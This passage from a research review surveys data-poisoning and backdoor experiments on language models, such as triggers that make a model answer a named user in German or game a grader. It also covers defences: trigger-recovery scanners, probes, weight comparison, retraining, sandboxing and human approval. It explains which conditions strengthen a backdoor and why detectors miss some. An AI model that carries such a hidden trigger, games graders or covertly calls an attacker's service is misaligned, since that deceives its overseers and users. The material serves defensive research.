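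Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples at a time and then asked it unrelated questions. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criterion for a task, for instance by satisfying a grader without doing the work well. Each had a system prompt that described passing the grading script as the only goal. The clean examples were answers Qwen3-8B gave to similar tasks before fine-tuning, under a normal system prompt.

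After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under the grading prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, the same model's rate was 4.5%, so a tester who didn't use the grading prompt would have seen nothing unusual.

A second experiment had a larger effect. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no such effect. The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which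 a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't visibly contain it. This requires the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to start from the same parameters, which an outsider can't arrange for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two features, the task and the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Regularization, a penalty for moving far from the original model, favours the explanation that needs the smaller change. The task makes up much more of the input than the trigger name, so the model learns to associate the trait with the task. The trait then does not appear in response to an ordinary chat question that contains the trigger but not the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

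In their formula, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary chat after the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly the penalty holds back changes tied to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values from the paper, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

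| Clean examples added | $L$ |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 10,000 of the same kind | 69% |
| 100,000 of the same kind | 76% |
| 100,000 unrelated | 3% |

This closely matches the German experiment, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. The formula also fails to predict that for another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, 50,000 poisoned examples were enough without any clean data.

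It is uncertain whether any of this happens in pre-training. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on data they had constructed, nearly always training only a small set of added parameters. They also found that the effect weakened again when heavy dilution left less than one poisoned example in the average batch, which is normal for web poison. A pre-training corpus already supplies plenty of clean text, so the main lesson is for auditors, who should test a suspicious source together with clean documents in the same format. Unrelated text may not reveal the backdoor. In the grading experiment, using maths problems as the clean data gave a misalignment rate of only 6.0%.

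Other fine-tuning poison is hard to find even in a complete dataset. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes data that made models more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. In its tests, even defences with very generous access to information had little effect. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda later identified the hidden trait in Phantom Transfer data without being told what to look for. But they had both poisoned and clean datasets, while the developer of a web corpus has no copy known to be clean.

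### Searching a model for its trigger

If poisoned data gets into training, the developer can still check the trained model for backdoors. Ordinary malware scanners won't find them. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, these scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is something the model has learned. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{14}$ three-token strings.

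Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a shortcut. Models often memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so a defender can get a model to reveal its own trigger:

1. Give the model only the markup that normally comes before a user's message, and sample 510 continuations with different settings.
2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measure the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the output very different and more predictable, while the rest of the prompt pays it little attention in the network's attention layers.

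The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. According to AI News, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models and recovered working triggers from most of the models backdoored to write vulnerable code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor comes from supervised fine-tuning, and the scanner may not work as well on web poison. Fine-tuning examples directly follow the chat markup, so prompting the model with that markup is a good way to recover them, but a poisoned web page may contain no such markup. The model may also memorize a few hundred pages in a huge corpus less well. Finally, a gibberish payload makes the output less predictable, while the scanner looks for unusually predictable output.

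Triggers that are topics or styles are also hard to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This experiment tested only the scanner's premise, because it used one sampling setting and the full scanner uses 510. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the payload. They recovered such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

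Another approach is to optimise a candidate trigger until it produces the suspected behaviour. A method called CSO did this well for classifiers in *CSO-LLM* (2026) and for backdoors that lengthen a model's answers in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026). In the second study, CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30 on a three-token trigger, while the rival method scored 7 to 19. The maximum score is ten per trigger token, so the scores are probably counts of recovered tokens over ten runs, not of complete triggers. The models included Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which companies had already pre-trained, so these backdoors were also added after pre-training.

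A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, covers several kinds of attack and payload. Some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself, so a developer might not know what to remove.

### Detecting a backdoor without being able to switch it off

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In fine-tuned sleeper-agent models, probes predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Some of these probes were built from general question-and-answer pairs, without knowledge of the trigger.

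If a probe finds the direction in which activations move when a backdoor is active, pushing them the other way might switch the backdoor off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probe direction worked no better than random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't have the trigger. The paper studied open models that someone modifies after release, so its negative result is limited evidence about web poisoning in particular.

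*LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It split activations into separate features, many of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Removing these features rarely stopped the backdoor from switching the output language, but certain features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, did control the switch. An accurate detector may therefore rely on a part of the network that registers the trigger but doesn't cause the behaviour.

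Comparing a model's parameters before and after training is a way to look for backdoors without triggered prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the parameters of fine-tuned models to find behaviours that fine-tuning added. This approach is less suited to pre-training backdoors, because the base model is already poisoned and there is no clean version to compare it with.

### Removal by further training

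Clean training removes a backdoor fastest when it contradicts the payload, but a developer who doesn't know the payload has to guess what would contradict it. Clean reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. Zhang used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside service that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models consulted it in at most 0.2% of cases. The service gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward, and clean reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on others. Hu and colleagues saw little change during reinforcement learning, presumably because their payload earned no reward.

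Targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method, looks for changes to the model's internal activations that bring out an unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the method removed backdoors better when the trigger was unknown, though again not in models poisoned through web pages. The developer still has to specify which behaviour is unwanted.

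*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) combines detection with removal. It searches for words that have an unusual effect on the model's representation (a list of numbers) of a text. Adding a trigger word barely changed the representation in a clean BERT, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the similarity fell to 0.08 in a backdoored BERT, where all texts with the trigger had nearly the same representation. The defender then blocks inputs containing the words found and trains the model to ignore them. Across 15 models and nine tasks, Patronus found at least 98.3% of the backdoors and reduced attack success to the level of clean models.

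Zhao and colleagues call these pre-training backdoors, but their attacker, like that of Kurita and colleagues, controls the training procedure and publishes the resulting model. Such an attacker can train the model to map every text containing the trigger to a chosen representation, which creates the pattern that Patronus detects. Ordinary next-token training on poisoned web pages may not produce such a clear pattern. Patronus also draws its candidate triggers from a list of 7,000 words, so it would probably miss a trigger made of a row of rare punctuation marks.

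### Limiting what an agent can do

Measures in deployment can work even if nobody finds the backdoor. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises log files doesn't need passwords or permission to install software. A sandbox isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer. If the sandbox also allows connections only to approved addresses, the payload of Hu and colleagues fails because the agent can't download the attacker's script.

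The system can also ask a person to confirm risky actions, such as running downloaded code or deleting files. This is less reliable when the action looks normal, such as downloading a script in response to a setup request. People who have to approve many commands may also stop reading them.

Hu and colleagues counted commands in the models' output without running them, so their success rates don't account for any of these barriers. The barriers also don't stop every payload. A sandbox can't correct a slanted product recommendation or prevent harm from insecure code that someone later uses outside it. Zhang found that answers from the attacker's service during reinforcement learning could give a model brand preferences that persisted even when it no longer used the service. Developers therefore need to restrict outside connections during training as well.

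### Who has the advantage?

Souly and colleagues expected their paper to help defenders more than attackers because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects anything. The defender can use detectors developed after the attacker posted the text, and can search again whenever a better one appears. An attacker outside the training process also has little power to hide a backdoor inside the network. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained to produce the same activations as a clean model, but this requires control over the training.

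The counterargument is that the defender, unlike the attacker, doesn't know the trigger and must find it. A failed search is weak evidence that a model is clean, especially when the search method has only worked on backdoors planted during fine-tuning. Waiting until after training to inspect a model can also be expensive. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch.

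Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. If someone later discovered a trigger, the company could search the record for it and find out which models had trained on data containing it. The record wouldn't keep out poison from the web, which would be recorded along with the rest of the data.

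Defenders are in the strongest position when their defence doesn't depend on the trigger, as with stripping comments or blocking unapproved connections. When they have to search for the trigger, a blind contest could help to settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. One team would poison a pre-training corpus, and another would inspect the data and the finished model without knowing what the first had planted. The poisoned models that Zhang, Rando and colleagues plan to release could be used for the model inspection, provided that the searchers don't look up the triggers.
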